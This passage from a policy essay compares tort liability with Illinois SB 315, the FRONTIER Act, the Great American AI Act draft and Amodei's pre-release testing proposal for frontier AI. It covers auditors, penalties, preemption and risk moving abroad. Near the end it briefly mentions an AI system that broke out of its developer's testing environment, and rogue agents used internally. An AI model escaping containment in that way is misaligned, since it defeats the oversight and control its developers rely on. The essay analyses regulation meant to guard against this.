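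Lawsuits are also wasteful, since legal costs can exceed what victims receive. This is a serious objection to lawsuits for minor injuries, but it matters less for catastrophes. In the running example, liability makes a developer with $50 billion take both precautions, which saves society $240 million a year. Even if legal costs equaled the remaining expected damages of $50 million, the benefit would still be large.

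### What the alternatives would do

The table compares lawsuits with one law and three proposals. The FRONTIER Act is a revised version of the part of the June draft that deals with frontier models.

| Approach | Who checks the developer | When | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort law | Victims and courts | After someone is hurt | It pays damages |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
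| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | A federally licensed verifier the developer hires | Within a year of the law passing, then every six months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or a court order |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | An auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Audits every year, with verifiers assessing the largest developers continuously | The same daily fines, and the government can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
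| Amodei's proposal (June 2026) | A government agency or an authorised private tester | Before release | The government can block or reverse the release |

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

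The engrossed text (the bill as amended before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to the unredacted documents they reasonably need. Auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. The developer has to publish each report, with redactions, within 30 days. These rules address some of the conflicts of interest that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

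The penalties are also small. If the developer with $20 billion promised to take precaution A and then skipped it, it would save about $50 million a year after allowing for the higher damages it expected to pay, so a $3 million fine wouldn't deter it. It could also avoid the fine by leaving A out of its framework.

The mandatory audits may be more useful in court. The Illinois General Assembly gave victims no new right to sue over violations but left their existing rights unchanged. If a published audit showed that a developer had ignored its own safety rules, a victim could use it as evidence of carelessness and would have less research to do.

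### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Under the draft, verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate and whether the developer followed them. The government could also order extra audits, for example after a serious safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups soon opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

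On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Fines of $1 million a day add up to $365 million a year. That is more than the cost of A and B together, so a developer in the running example would comply if it expected the government to discover the violation and impose the full fine.

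The new bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. This is an emergency power rather than a licensing requirement, because a developer could release a model without permission.

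Verifiers would apply a weaker standard than negligence law does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the system in the running example brings society $1 billion of benefits a year. With no precautions, it causes $500 million of expected harm, so it would pass. Under Hand's formula, the developer would still have to take both precautions A and B. A developer could therefore satisfy its verifier and still be negligent, which is a good reason not to let verification protect it from lawsuits.

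Verifiers would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can do reliably. But the bill does give them a reason to report problems. The government would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved a model that turned out to lack adequate safety measures, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer ignored.

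### What would happen to state tort law

For three years, the June draft would override state laws that specifically target AI model development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, the override expressly excludes common-law remedies, including the ordinary right to sue for negligence. Developers would get no immunity, but verifiers would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. That immunity might do little harm in a catastrophe, since a verifier is likely to worry more about losing its licence than about a lawsuit it couldn't pay for.

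However, a state might not be able to pass a statute making frontier developers strictly liable, because a court could see it as a law about AI development rather than a common-law remedy. The draft could therefore block the early legislation that Weil wants while leaving judges free to make similar changes more slowly.

The July bill would instead stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets, so Illinois's audits might never begin. The summary of the bill doesn't mention common-law remedies, but the bill does preserve "generally applicable laws". Negligence and product liability are generally applicable, so they would probably survive. A strict liability statute might survive too, because it would make developers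 pay for harm without requiring them to publish or audit anything.

Past votes suggest that Congress will be wary of overriding the states. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. The new bills, however, are much narrower than that pause.

### Testing AI models like aircraft

Anthropic had supported laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and he compares frontier models with planes, cars and drugs. Under his proposal, developers would have to let qualified outsiders test a powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. If the government judged the risks unacceptable,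 it could block the release.

OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release. The difference matters most when a model is both profitable and dangerous, because a developer might release it despite a bad report.

In theory, the power to block a release solves several problems with liability. It works even if the developer has no money, and nobody has to wait for a near miss or prove causation. But the government must still decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. The results of the laboratory trial of beginners, for example, left open the possibility that AI more than doubled their odds of success. Blocking every model with results like these could keep many useful products off the market, while approving them all would make the power almost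 worthless. Aviation regulators can learn from a long record of crashes, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

Private testers could also repeat the failures behind the Boeing 737 MAX, whose regulator relied on the manufacturer's own employees. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He wants protection against political favouritism, since an official who can block any release could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. His own company would have to obey the rules, but it could afford to comply more easily than a smaller competitor.

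### Developers that escape the rules

A company can train a dangerous model before it earns much money. Illinois would not require audits of such a company until its revenue passed $500 million. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold for audits, $50 million over three years, but the developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would therefore avoid both audit requirements. Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory because, according to Quartz (2026), it requires either high AI revenue or high research spending. Its computing power threshold is also a tenth of the one in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act.

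Foreign developers are a problem for every approach. A victim might win a judgment against a Chinese company but have no way to collect. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's tort judgments, but accepts that this may not be practical. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a foreign company that sells to Americans, but a company with no staff or property in the United States could ignore the fines. Tort law has one advantage here, because victims can sue an American business that uses a foreign model carelessly. That business could owe the full damages under joint and several liability, so it would have a reason to check the model first.

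The FRONTIER Act treats releasing the weights of an existing model as a substantial change that requires a new report on its risks, and Amodei's proposal could stop the release altogether. But once people have downloaded the weights, no government can take back every copy, so the power to reverse a release is of little use. The publisher could still be liable for later harm. Weil thinks Meta might plausibly have to pay if terrorists used a modified version of its model to make a biological weapon, though he also thinks open models may need direct regulation.

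Rules about releasing models can completely miss models that a company uses only internally, even though their developers are already known. Announcing the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Blocking that system's release wouldn't have prevented the escape.

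The Illinois law requires large developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the government suspend internal use in an emergency. Amodei's proposal includes tests for loss of control, but the power it gives the government concerns deployment. That power would need to cover internal use to deal with the rogue agents that most worry some researchers. Negligence law already applies to internal use, although victims may struggle to learn what happened inside the company.

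### Whether the risk would move abroad

If American developers have to spend more on safety, some of their customers may switch to foreign models. Suppose a new law would cut an American system's yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.6% to 0.1%, but might also drive the system off the market, in which case a foreign system with a 1% yearly risk would replace it. The law would still reduce the expected risk if the chance of that replacement was below about 56%.

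This example probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that the foreign system wouldn't otherwise exist. If that system was already running, gaining some American customers might add little to its risk. Slowing American developers could even slow their foreign rivals, because progress in one country can speed up work in another. Weil gives the example of Chinese developers learning from a model that Meta published.

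The cost of a policy also affects how many customers would leave. An annual audit is cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, so it is unlikely to drive much business abroad. Strict liability for a $50 billion disaster, or a long delay before release, could drive away much more.

Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate their safety rules, share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Shared rules would leave developers fewer places to avoid them, and chip restrictions could slow those outside the group. But a country excluded from the group might race harder to build its own chips and models, and would have less reason to cooperate on safety.
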